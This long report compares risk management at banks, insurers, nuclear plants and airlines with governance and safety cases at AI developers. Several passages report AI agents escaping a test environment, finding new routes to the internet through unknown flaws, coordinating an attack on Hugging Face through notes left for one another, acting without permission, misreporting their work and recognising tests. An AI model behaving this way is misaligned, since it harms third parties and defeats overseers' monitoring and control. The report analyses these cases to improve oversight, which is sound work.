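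The two results are compatible because Ellul and Yerramilli measured how senior and well paid the risk officer was, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured mostly whether the post existed. A bank that appoints a risk officer only because the law requires it may give that person little power. The post could even do harm if traders assume that someone else is watching for danger. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite earlier research that found banks used more derivatives after hiring a chief risk officer.

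The best-known study of risk management at insurers, *The Value of Enterprise Risk Management* (Hoyt and Liebenberg, 2011), measures company value rather than safety. Hoyt and Liebenberg searched news reports and company filings on 117 listed US insurers from 1998 to 2005 for signs of enterprise risk management, such as a chief risk officer or a risk committee. Insurers that had adopted it were worth about 20% more by Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its assets.

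Hoyt and Liebenberg accounted for some kinds of insurer being more likely to adopt the practice. However, a public announcement is weak evidence of how well a company manages its risks, and successful insurers may find it easier to pay for a risk department. A higher share value also does not mean that outsiders are safer.

### Power's critique

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Risk Management of Nothing* (2009) that enterprise risk management often produces paperwork instead of control.

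He thought that companies treated risk appetite like a thermostat setting, with one fixed level for the whole organisation. In practice, a trader, a lawyer and a director may have very different ideas of what is acceptable, and they change their minds as events unfold. A written statement of risk appetite can hide these disagreements.

Power also traced the method to accounting and auditing. Auditors need evidence, so companies produce forms, signatures and minutes that show they followed a process. Staff may then put more effort into completing the register than into checking whether it is accurate. In an earlier pamphlet, *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004), he argued that professionals were increasingly managing the risk to their own reputations.

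His last criticism was that the method covers only one company's aims and controls, and so misses the connections between companies that made the 2008 crisis so severe. He suggested learning from business continuity planning, in which staff ask how they would keep working if something they depend on failed.

Power bases his essay on how organisations behave and does not test his argument statistically. The Dodd-Frank results support him, because banks complied with the law without becoming safer as a result. Ellul and Yerramilli's results suggest that he is wrong if he means that risk functions never work, since banks with more powerful risk functions had smaller losses.

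His second criticism applies to AI developers. A risk register entry about models escaping would not by itself have stopped OpenAI's hacking test in June 2026, which on-call staff let continue despite a correct alert.

### What AI developers could copy

Stress tests are the easiest part of banks' and insurers' risk management for AI developers to copy because they require no loss data. For example, a developer could assume that someone has stolen the weights of its newest model and ask each team how many engineers it would need for the next two months.

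| Team | Work after the theft | Engineers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Information security | Find the intruder and rebuild the affected systems | 60 |
| Safety research | Test what the stolen copy could do without its safeguards | 30 |
| Misuse enforcement | Look for attacks that use the copy | 15 |
| Product | Answer customers' questions and keep services running | 35 |

The teams need 140 engineers in total. If only 90 people at the company have the right skills, the plans cannot all work, even though each looks reasonable alone. The developer would discover this shortage without knowing whether the chance of a theft is 1% or 20%. It could then train more people or decide in advance which work to stop.

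The finance team could use the same scenario to estimate how long the developer's cash would last if it lost customers and paused a release. The safety team could then find out whether the finance team planned to save money by cutting safety staff. The scenario can start after the theft, so the developer does not have to predict how it would happen. Few people would have predicted that OpenAI's agents would organise an attack by leaving notes for one another, but anyone could have tested a scenario that began with a model already inside another company's servers.

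The capital formula is much less useful to AI developers. To use it, a developer would need to know how much it could lose from each risk in a 1-in-200 year and how the risks are correlated, and it has no records from which to estimate either.

The formula can also miss rare disasters. Suppose a developer faces three independent disasters, each with a 0.4% chance a year and a cost of $10 billion. Each is rarer than 1 in 200, so each alone requires no capital, and the formula gives a total of zero. But the chance that at least one happens is about 1.2%, which is more than 1 in 200. To meet the same standard for all three together, the developer would need $10 billion.

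Capital is also less useful to an AI developer than to an insurer. An insurer mostly owes its customers money, so it can meet its obligations if it has enough capital. A developer can't recall stolen weights, however much money it has. A reserve could still pay safety and security staff during a crisis and compensate some of the people the developer had harmed.

### Why insurers struggle to cover AI

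A developer could try to insure some of its risks, but insurers find these losses hard to price, largely because one flaw could affect many customers at once.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss caused by an AI model. Its average payout is $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will pay about $19 million in a 1-in-200 year. If all 1,000 businesses use the same model and a single flaw would hit them all at once, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer pays $1 billion in a bad year.

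| | Independent losses | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims in a year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Claims in a 1-in-200 year | $19 million | $1 billion |
| Extra capital needed | $9 million | $990 million |
| Yearly cost of that capital at 10% | $0.9 million | $99 million |
| Premium per business | $10,900 | $109,000 |

Each business has the same chance of a loss in both columns, but its premium is ten times as high in the second. Most businesses would probably not buy the policy at that price. The insurer also does not know which column is closer to the truth, so it may prefer not to offer a policy.

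OpenAI has obtained cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, according to people quoted in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. Another person said the figure was much lower, but all agreed the cover was far too small for the multibillion-dollar claims the company could face. Kevin Kalinich, who leads cyber risk work at the insurance broker Aon, said the industry did not yet have enough capacity for companies that provide AI models. According to P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence, he told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb one company's AI failure but not thousands of claims caused by a flaw in a widely used model.

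AI developers have already incurred large losses without a catastrophe. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single lawsuit by authors whose books it had pirated to train its models, according to S&P Global. That is five times the highest figure reported for OpenAI's insurance cover.

Insurers are also withdrawing cover for AI-related damage from businesses that use AI. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked US state regulators to let them exclude this damage from general liability policies, which cover harm that a business causes to others. Regulators approved more than 80% of these requests, and the exclusions began to take effect in January 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. *Who’s left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* (LaPorte, 2026) reports that insurers had won approval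 for AI exclusions in all 50 states by July.

Many insurance policies used to cover AI by accident because they did not mention it. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, warns that insurers are rewriting cyber, professional liability and other policies independently. A business might have several policies, none of which covers a particular AI failure.

The developer may not pay for the failure either. P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft limit their liability to the fees a customer has paid over 12 months. A business that pays $50,000 a year for a model and loses $5 million because of an error could recover at most $50,000 from the developer, and possibly nothing from its insurer. The limit may not apply to claims from injured people who aren't customers, since they never agreed to it.

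*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article published by OECD.AI, argues that insurers should require customers to manage AI risks instead of excluding those risks from coverage, much as they eventually did with cyber risk. CSIS says that businesses would adopt safer practices to get lower premiums, and that the best of these could become industry standards.

Requiring customers to take precautions could work well for risks that they control. For example, an insurer could require a hospital to have a doctor check a model's advice. Such requirements would do much less about a flaw in the model itself, because thousands of careful customers could still suffer losses on the same day. An insurer could cap the total it would pay for any one model's failure, but somebody else would then have to bear the remaining losses.

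## How do nuclear plants and airlines handle conflicts between safety and security?

A lock that keeps out an attacker can also keep out someone trying to prevent an accident. European regulators have changed their advice on locked cockpits twice since 2015 for this reason. Before making any change to safety or security, US nuclear plants must check whether improving one would harm the other. Their operators also inspect one another. AI developers could copy several of these practices, but they would have to work much faster, and an AI system, unlike a reactor, may look for ways around its barriers.

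### The cockpit door

After the hijackings of September 11, 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors strong enough to resist intruders. If the pilots do not respond, cabin crew can enter a code on a keypad, but a pilot inside can refuse entry even after a correct code, according to 50SkyShades' *Germanwings crash*. This prevents a hijacker from getting in by forcing a flight attendant to reveal the code.

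On March 24, 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 locked his captain out of the cockpit. According to the *Final Report* (2016) by BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100 feet within half a minute of the captain leaving. People outside rang the buzzer, called on the interphone and finally struck the door violently. The cockpit door held, and the plane hit a mountainside about ten minutes after the descent began, killing all 150 people on board.

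The door's designers had assumed that attackers would be in the cabin and that the pilots would want to land safely. FlightGlobal reports that BEA acknowledged the door had contributed to the crash but did not recommend changing it, because it considered an attack from the cabin the greater risk. If the cabin crew could always open the door, they could reach a suicidal pilot, but a hijacker could also force them to open it.

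Three days after the crash, EASA (2015), the European Union's aviation safety agency, instead recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times or take equivalent measures. When one pilot left, a flight attendant could step in.

Australia's regulator found that the two-person cockpit rule took cabin crew away from their safety work, complicated pilots' entry and exit, and gave intruders another chance to enter, according to Transportation Today. A critic quoted by 50SkyShades argued that flight attendants would also need screening as strict as the pilots'. In July 2016 EASA let each airline assess the risks and decide whether to keep the rule. SWISS, which belongs to the same group as Germanwings, then dropped it, according to 50SkyShades' *SWISS two-persons-in-the-cockpit rule to be abolished*.

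EASA changed its advice again on May 18, 2026. Its *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) recommends keeping two people in the cockpit at all times, mainly because a pilot who is alone may become ill. In 2024, for example, a Lufthansa co-pilot lost consciousness while the captain was out of the cockpit. EASA also concluded from experience in the United States, China, Japan and elsewhere that the practice had not created greater dangers than the one it prevents. Airlines can still use another method if they show that it is equally safe.

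The case for a second person in the cockpit is stronger for illness than for sabotage. If a pilot faints, a flight attendant only has to open the door to let the other pilot back in, but an attendant might be unable to stop a pilot who is determined to crash. Deliberate crashes are also too rare to show whether the practice prevents them. At the time of the Germanwings crash, the Aviation Safety Network listed 14 accidents and incidents that pilots of commercial aircraft had caused on purpose.

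### What INSAG-24 recommends

Nuclear plants face the same conflict between safety and security, but at many more doors. The main international guidance is *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010), usually called INSAG-24, which a group of safety experts wrote for the International Atomic Energy Agency. Here too, safety concerns accidents and security concerns deliberate attacks.

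Many measures at nuclear plants improve both safety and security. The thick structure around a reactor keeps radiation in after an accident and keeps attackers out. Plants also have backup safety equipment in case one set fails, so a saboteur has to disable several targets. But a barrier that delays attackers can also delay firefighters or block an escape route, and guards may choose positions that put vital equipment in their line of fire.

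Safety and security staff also treat information differently. Safety staff report faults widely so that other plants can avoid them, while security staff tell as few people as possible. INSAG-24 recommends openness about most safety matters, but not about details that would help an attacker, such as an analysis of which failures would do the most damage.

Its other main recommendations are:

- One chain of managers should be responsible for both safety and security, including in an emergency.
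- Safety and security specialists should both examine a change before the plant makes it.
- Guards and operators should train together, for instance in an exercise where attackers break in and try to cause an accident.
- If a conflict is unavoidable, the plant should choose whatever minimises the overall risk to the public.

Minimising the overall risk is hard because safety engineers and security planners measure risk differently. Safety engineers often estimate the probability of an accident. Security planners rarely do this for an attack, and instead prepare for a "design basis threat", the government's description of the attackers a plant must be able to defeat. A manager may therefore have to compare the estimated probability of an accident with a description of possible attackers.

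### How a US plant reviews a change

In 2009, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a rule requiring nuclear plants to check for conflicts between safety and security, as part of a wider revision of security rules after the September 11 attacks (NRC, *Power Reactor Security Requirements*, 2009). Under the rule, 10 CFR 73.58, a plant must assess and manage possible harm to safety, security and the emergency plan before it changes equipment, procedures, access or guard duties (NRC, *Safety/security interface requirements for nuclear power reactors*, 2009). If staff find a conflict, they must tell the people affected and take steps to compensate for it.

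NRC's *Managing the Safety/Security Interface* (2015) describes one acceptable way to do this. Suppose security staff want to put a locked steel gate across a corridor that leads to an important pump. The review might go as follows:

1. Security staff describe the gate to people who know the plant's operations, fire protection and emergency planning.
2. The reviewers go through a list of screening questions. The NRC suggests 16, including whether a barrier would make it harder to reach firefighting equipment.
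3. If the answer to any question is yes, the reviewers look for a remedy, such as an override key or a second route to the pump. They do not have to reject the gate.
4. Managers tell operators and guards about the gate, update the emergency procedures and only then install it.
5. Auditors check at least every 24 months that such reviews are working.

The same process applies to changes on the safety side. A maintenance crew that wants to put up scaffolding has to consider whether it would block the guards' view or line of fire. The NRC's questions also cover software, such as whether a password on a device used to shut down the reactor could make operators lose critical time.

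Nuclear plants already had committees and procedures for reviewing changes, and the NRC lets them use these instead of creating new ones, which keeps costs down. This approach fails if nobody recognises a parked trailer or a new password as a change worth reviewing.

The rule may change. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (June 2026) proposed replacing it with a shorter requirement to evaluate and manage such changes, and leaving the details to guidance. There was no sign of a final rule by late November. The NRC said it wants to simplify its regulations, and did not give failed reviews as a reason. NRC's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* reported no known problems with the guidance for conducting them.

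### When the card reader failed

In 1986, a large pipe burst at the Surry nuclear plant in Virginia, and steam and water soaked an electronic card reader about 50 feet away. Key cards then stopped opening the plant's doors, which temporarily trapped an operator in a stairway. Staff opened the control room doors and posted guards there instead. The plant later installed electric override switches.

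In a 1995 analysis, NRC staff estimated how likely locked doors were to stop operators from preventing a meltdown. NRC's *Impact of Locked Doors and Barriers on Plant and Personnel Safety* multiplies three probabilities. For the fastest type of accident considered, they were:

- 1% that the card readers fail, based on one failure in 138 incidents in which fire protection systems went off
- 1% that no override key or other release works
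- 12% that operators cannot break through three doors in time, given up to six minutes for each door and five minutes to fetch tools

The product of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.12 is 0.000012, or about 1 in 83,000. The NRC gave the problem a low priority because an evaluation and modifications would have cost about $1.1 million per plant and almost all plants already had override keys.

The calculation assumes that the three failures are independent, but steam that ruins a card reader could also stop an operator from reaching the keyhole. If the override failed in half of these cases instead of 1%, the result would be 50 times as high, at 0.06%. The NRC's decision still looks reasonable, because its other figures imply that even that failure rate would raise the yearly chance of a meltdown by only 1% to 2% of its existing value.

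### Analysing accidents and attacks together

The NRC's calculation includes accidents but not the attackers the locks are meant to stop. Engineers who design industrial control systems can include both in an attack-fault tree, a diagram that combines a fault tree and an attack tree. The event they want to prevent goes at the top. Below it, an OR gate means that any one of several events is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them must happen. At an AND gate, the analyst multiplies the events' probabilities if they are independent.

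Suppose a chemical plant is considering a password for its emergency shutdown panel (all figures are illustrative). The event at the top is an explosion, and an OR gate below it leads to two branches:

- Accident: a dangerous fault occurs, which has a 10% chance a year, AND operators fail to shut the plant down in time. They fail in 1% of cases without a password and 3% with one.
- Attack: an intruder gains access to the panel, which has a 2% chance a year, AND manages to cause an explosion. The intruder succeeds in 50% of cases without a password and 5% with one.

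Without the password, the yearly chance of an explosion is 0.1% from accidents and 1% from attacks, or about 1.1% in total. The password raises the accident figure to 0.3% and cuts the attack figure to 0.1%, for a total of 0.4%. This reduces the total risk by almost two-thirds, but a safety team that looked only at accidents would object that the password tripled the risk.

The plant could also add an override button that works without the password but sounds an alarm in the guards' office. Suppose operators then fail in 1.2% of cases and intruders succeed in 10%. The table gives the yearly chance of an explosion for each design.

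| Design | Intruder reaches the panel: 2% a year | Intruder reaches the panel: 0.2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| No password | 1.10% | 0.20% |
| Password | 0.40% | 0.31% |
| Password with alarmed override | 0.32% | 0.14% |

The password on its own does more good than harm only if the chance of an intruder is above about 0.44% a year, and no plant could estimate that chance so precisely. But the override is the best design in both columns, so the plant can choose it without deciding how likely an intruder is.

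An attacker might cause the fault and jam the panel at the same time, in which case the two branches are no longer separate and the analyst has to add a third. The tree also leaves out any attack nobody has thought of.

### Why nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had made a similar mistake. That reactor was running at low power and they recovered, but nobody passed the lesson on to Three Mile Island.

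The accident hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. The NRC temporarily shut other reactors of the same design and paused licensing of new ones, and public opposition grew. Executives realised that an accident at the worst-run plant in the country could put them all out of business. *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 history of the period, takes its title from this idea.

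Before the end of 1979, the operators had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff borrowed from other companies, visit each plant about every two years, watch people work and grade the plant. INPO also collects reports of faults and sends the lessons to every operator. The grades are confidential, but chief executives learn in front of their peers how their plants compare with others.

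Besides embarrassment, operators faced financial and regulatory pressure. Their mutual insurer takes INPO's grades into account when it sets premiums. Under federal law, every operator may also have to contribute if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's own insurance covers. The NRC could also act when INPO's criticism failed. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its managers to fix the problems. The NRC closed the plant in 1987 after finding that control room staff had been sleeping on duty, and the company's top two executives left the following year after another critical INPO report.

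Unplanned automatic shutdowns at US reactors fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules and operators gained experience, so nobody can say how much. Neither INPO nor the NRC noticed that acid was eating through the reactor's steel lid at Davis-Besse. When workers discovered the damage in 2002, the acid had eaten almost all the way through.

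INPO had the advantage that most utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies, which could help another plant without losing customers. Many plants later competed to sell power, and Hausman found that their safety did not suffer, but by then INPO had been operating for about two decades.

### What AI developers could copy

The NRC approves a reactor's design in advance, and the design stays much the same for decades. Reviewers can compare a proposed change with a detailed description of how the plant should work. AI developers have no equivalent description of a model, because the model's behaviour comes from training, and they may replace the model within months.

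A model can also search for weaknesses in the barriers around it. When OpenAI closed one route that its agents had to the internet in July 2026, the agents found another through a previously unknown flaw. The NRC could estimate the chance of a broken card reader from past incidents. A developer can rely much less on its record of containing its last model, because the next one may be better at finding weaknesses.

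An escaping model resembles both an accident and a deliberate attack, which INSAG-24 treats as separate categories. OpenAI did not intend its agents to escape, but they looked for a way out much as an intruder would probe a barrier. The Germanwings co-pilot is a better comparison than the burst pipe at Surry, because he was already inside the cockpit and controlled the lock on its door. The practical lesson for developers is that a model should not be able to switch off its own monitoring or approve its own access requests.

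Reviewing changes in advance would still work if developers limited it to the changes that matter most and made it quick. Before a risky test or a new restriction, a safety researcher and a security engineer could spend an hour on questions like these:

- Does the test switch off a safeguard that another team is relying on?
- If the model got out, which systems and passwords could it reach?
- Would a new limit on access stop researchers from examining the model, or on-call staff from shutting it down?
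- How would staff tell a real escape from behaviour that the test is meant to produce?

The last question could have helped the on-call staff who let OpenAI's hacking test continue. A developer that writes a safety case could include the answers in it.

AI developers could apply INSAG-24's advice on emergencies with little adjustment. They could put one person in charge of any incident that involves both a misbehaving model and a breach, and have safety and security staff practise together. They could also give staff emergency overrides that leave a record, so that strict access controls don't stop someone from switching off a model. Developers could tell one another how a model escaped without publishing a flaw that others could still exploit.

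AI developers would find it harder to arrange inspections by competitors. They depend on one another's safety, as Anthropic has told investors, but they also compete for customers, guard their methods and worry about antitrust law. A presidential commission saw similar obstacles when it considered INPO as a model for oil companies after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill. Independent assessors can avoid some of these problems because they do not sell rival models.

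But assessors would lack the support that INPO had from the NRC. US law does not require a licence to train or release a frontier model, so no regulator can revoke a developer's licence after a bad inspection. The government did force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026, but it used export controls, which are not designed for routine safety inspections.

A licensing agency would also need enough experts to judge what it was licensing. The NRC is losing some of its experts, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that those leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks". An AI regulator would have to compete for staff with the developers it inspected.

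## Who weighs the three risks together inside AI developers?

Safety and security staff increasingly review models together at the largest AI developers, but the published procedures give finance staff no formal role. Usually only the chief executive and the board are responsible for all three risks. Laws in California, New York and the European Union require developers to plan for safety and security together, but not for how either one affects the company's finances.

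### OpenAI's chain of approval

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The advisory group therefore cannot block a release on its own. It also doesn't have to see every decision. OpenAI says only that the group "may" review the result when a model is ready to move from research to staff use, or from staff use to release.

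OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, says the committee can supposedly halt releases, and notes that the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding on safety and security.

Before deploying a model, OpenAI has to write down why it accepts the remaining risk and what could make that reasoning out of date. For example, if OpenAI accepted the risk on the assumption that the model cannot reach the internet, it would have to reassess the risk before giving the model a browser.

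OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the people who can propose changes to it, including security but not finance executives by title: the advisory group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and "executive leadership". The finance chief could take part only as a member of executive leadership. OpenAI also said in December 2025 that it would set up a Frontier Risk Council, but its outside members were to be experienced cyber defenders, according to Bloomberg Government.

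Safety and security staff work most closely together in an emergency. OpenAI says its most serious monitoring alerts now go to the safety, security and research teams at the same time. IT之家 reports that a system called the Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the project has no off switch of its own. But someone has to be willing to interrupt valuable work, so a fast switch would not have helped in June 2026, when on-call staff let the hacking test continue.

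The reviews can also pass a model too early. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that a limited number of employees had begun to use. The model failed in new ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write better tests. Staff use served as a last test before release, but it exposed employees and the company's own systems to the risk.

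### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. The model was meant to handle longer tasks with less human help in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. It had improved on "model laziness", a tendency to slack off on difficult tasks. But Mint reported that in tests it sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and failed to tell users accurately what it had done.

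Customers pay for persistence. OpenAI had also trained it into the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so the company had recently seen what could go wrong.

On September 28, the day before its developer conference, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

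Under OpenAI's own procedure, the advisory group would have recommended what to do, leadership would have decided, and the board committee would have overseen the decision. Jain gave OpenAI's public explanation, and it is not clear what the advisory group recommended or whether the committee stepped in. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether safety staff overruled people who wanted to launch or everyone agreed. OpenAI probably lost little, because by mid-November it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

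A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had made the opposite decision about GPT-6 Astra, releasing it with restrictions. Experts testing the model had used it to find unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and to build working attacks on them, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). In simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, it was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to attack software suppliers without permission, Mint reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which sets out the test results, includes sections on internal deployment and on outside tests by the institute and by Apollo Research, a safety evaluator.

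One possible explanation is that a developer can limit dangerous hacking ability by choosing who gets access to it, whereas a model that misreports its own work would mislead every customer. If so, the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was an easy one, because the fault would have annoyed paying customers. The decision is weaker evidence that OpenAI would hold back a popular model that mainly endangered people other than its customers.

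### Safety cases

OpenAI has begun to use safety cases in these decisions. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to proceed. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that the method comes from safety-critical industries and that each argument covers a system in a given context. A safety case for a model in a sealed computing cluster would therefore not justify giving the same model to employees.

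Safety cases for frontier models usually rely on one or more of three arguments:

- Inability: the model could not cause the harm even if it tried. Hacking tests that the model fails would support this.
- Control: the model might be able to cause the harm, but isolation and monitoring would stop it. Evidence could include failed attempts by other models to break out of the same environment.
- Alignment: the model would not try. Evidence could include its behaviour when it has an opportunity to cheat.

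The inability argument is the simplest, but it no longer works for hacking once a developer has rated a model's hacking ability as critical. The developer then has to rely on control and alignment. Control depends on the security team isolating the model and the safety team monitoring it, so both teams have to contribute to the same argument. Alignment is hard to demonstrate if the model can tell that it is being tested, as Astra could about half the time.

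A safety case might have helped before the Hugging Face break-in. It would have had to state that the test environment kept agents off the internet. That claim was false, and one OpenAI team already knew in May that agents had got out. If that team had seen the safety case, they could have corrected the claim.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the same day the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability can bring unexpected behaviour. OpenAI's guidelines include keeping records of agents' activity in storage that nobody can alter, and tracking how often models recognise that they are being tested, with a run blocked if set limits are passed. They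 also advise hiding a model's written reasoning from the software that grades the model, so that training does not teach it to write reasoning that evades monitoring.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that these guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to staff use or release. In November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. A safety case brings safety and security evidence together, but a developer could complete one without mentioning that it would lose a large contract if it paused. Leaving that out may be sensible, since the cost of stopping does not make a model any safer. Someone still has to decide what to do if the safety case is weak and the contract is valuable.

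### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and divided its work among existing teams. The company reportedly described this as streamlining ahead of a public share sale.

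OpenAI denied the Financial Times report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the newspaper had not withdrawn its report.

Both accounts describe roughly the same arrangement, with different senior staff responsible for different dangers, but they differ on whether those people still form a team. Constantin thought no single team now had the whole picture. According to OpenAI, Jain does, at least for safety, but Jain also has to run the rest of the company's safety work. A dedicated team would have more time to look for dangers that fall under more than one person's responsibility, such as a model using its hacking skill to interfere with research on its successor.

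Several other leaders were leaving at about the same time, including the safety leader Johannes Heidecke, chief operating officer Brad Lightcap and chief revenue officer Denise Dresser, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). A company with few written rules for weighing safety against sales depends on people who remember how they settled earlier disagreements.

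### Anthropic's scaling officer, trust and founders

Anthropic has two main safety documents. Its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models in high-stakes settings and automated research. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025 to meet California's law and other rules, also covers cyberattacks, manipulation, the protection of model weights and the response to safety incidents, according to Anthropic.

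A Responsible Scaling Officer oversees Anthropic's voluntary policy. Under the versions in force in 2024 and 2025, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model could go ahead. The officer also had to check that major contracts were consistent with the policy, which is an unusually direct link between a safety post and commercial decisions. Jared Kaplan, one of the company's seven co-founders, took the post in October 2024. A co-founder has the standing to challenge the chief executive, but also has a large personal stake in the company's success.

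Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models and on whether it should continue developing and deploying them. The reports go to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, and outside reviewers can examine them. Employees can also report breaches of the policy anonymously. But Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026, so a report could easily come out too late to affect a release.

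The trust can elect a majority of the board, which can replace the chief executive, but the trust does not approve releases. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the seven co-founders hold, through a company that belongs to them, a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost all other matters. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they would keep that vote after doing so. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, though Anthropic can amend it.

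Public shareholders therefore have almost no way to force Anthropic to release models faster or more slowly. The trust and the founders could back a costly delay without fear of losing a shareholder vote. But the structure doesn't reduce Anthropic's bills. Google and Amazon can demand their minimum payments whoever controls the board, and Anthropic can raise money from new investors only if they want to buy its shares.

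In practice, Dario Amodei has weighed all three risks himself. As chief executive, he ordered the extra tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet during a funding round and announced the pretraining delay soon after the share sale. This lets someone who knows about both the danger and the money decide quickly. It also makes the result depend heavily on one person's judgement, and the trustees can review it only as well as their information allows.

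### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

Google, Microsoft and Meta make most of their money from products other than AI, so their senior managers weigh AI alongside much larger businesses. Each published a frontier safety framework in early 2025 that described who would review a dangerous model.

Google's Frontier Safety Framework named three councils that could approve a response once a model came close to a dangerous ability: an AGI Safety Council and a Responsibility and Safety Council at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, and a Trust and Compliance Council for the whole company. The framework did not specify which council would prevail if the three disagreed.

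Microsoft's framework came closest to describing a weighing of costs and benefits. Staff had to argue that they had reduced the model's risk to low or medium, and that the model's benefits outweighed the remaining risk. The executives responsible for AI governance, or people they appointed, then made the final decision. The framework was also subject to internal audit and board oversight.

Meta's gave the final decision to a leadership team, which could ask for more tests, require further safeguards or approve the release.

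All three frameworks covered the security of model weights, but none gave a finance officer a formal role. Finance staff may still have had influence, since executives who approve a release usually know how much revenue it should bring in. The omission means outsiders cannot see how those executives compare expected sales with expected harm.

### How twelve frameworks scored

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve developers' safety policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They work at or with SaferAI, a research organisation, and drew their 65 criteria from practices in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. They gave each company a percentage for every criterion, with a quotation and reasons, and combined the percentages into a weighted overall score. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

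The "peer ceiling" in the table is the score of an imaginary company that copied the best practice among the twelve on each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment, such as safeguards and security | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Governance has the widest gap, perhaps because it requires little new science. A company can follow banks' example and appoint a risk officer or an auditor, but nobody yet knows how to estimate the chance that a model will escape.

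Eight of the twelve developers scored 0% for having an executive dedicated to risk. Anthropic scored 75%, while Microsoft, Cohere and the Abu Dhabi technology company G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a related role. Seven of the twelve also scored 0% for involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues warn that without such independent checks, commercial pressure may override safety decisions.

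The low scores partly reflect the method. Stelling and colleagues graded what companies had written, so a developer would score badly if it had a powerful risk officer but hadn't documented the role, and well if it had an impressive policy that its staff ignored. They also used a standard that several of them had helped to write. Appointing a chief risk officer did not by itself make banks safer, which is another reason for caution.

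The complaint about vague wording is harder to dismiss. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who made the final decision or could veto it. Some commitments also became weaker between versions without explanation, so outsiders could not tell whether the company had learned something or lowered its standards.

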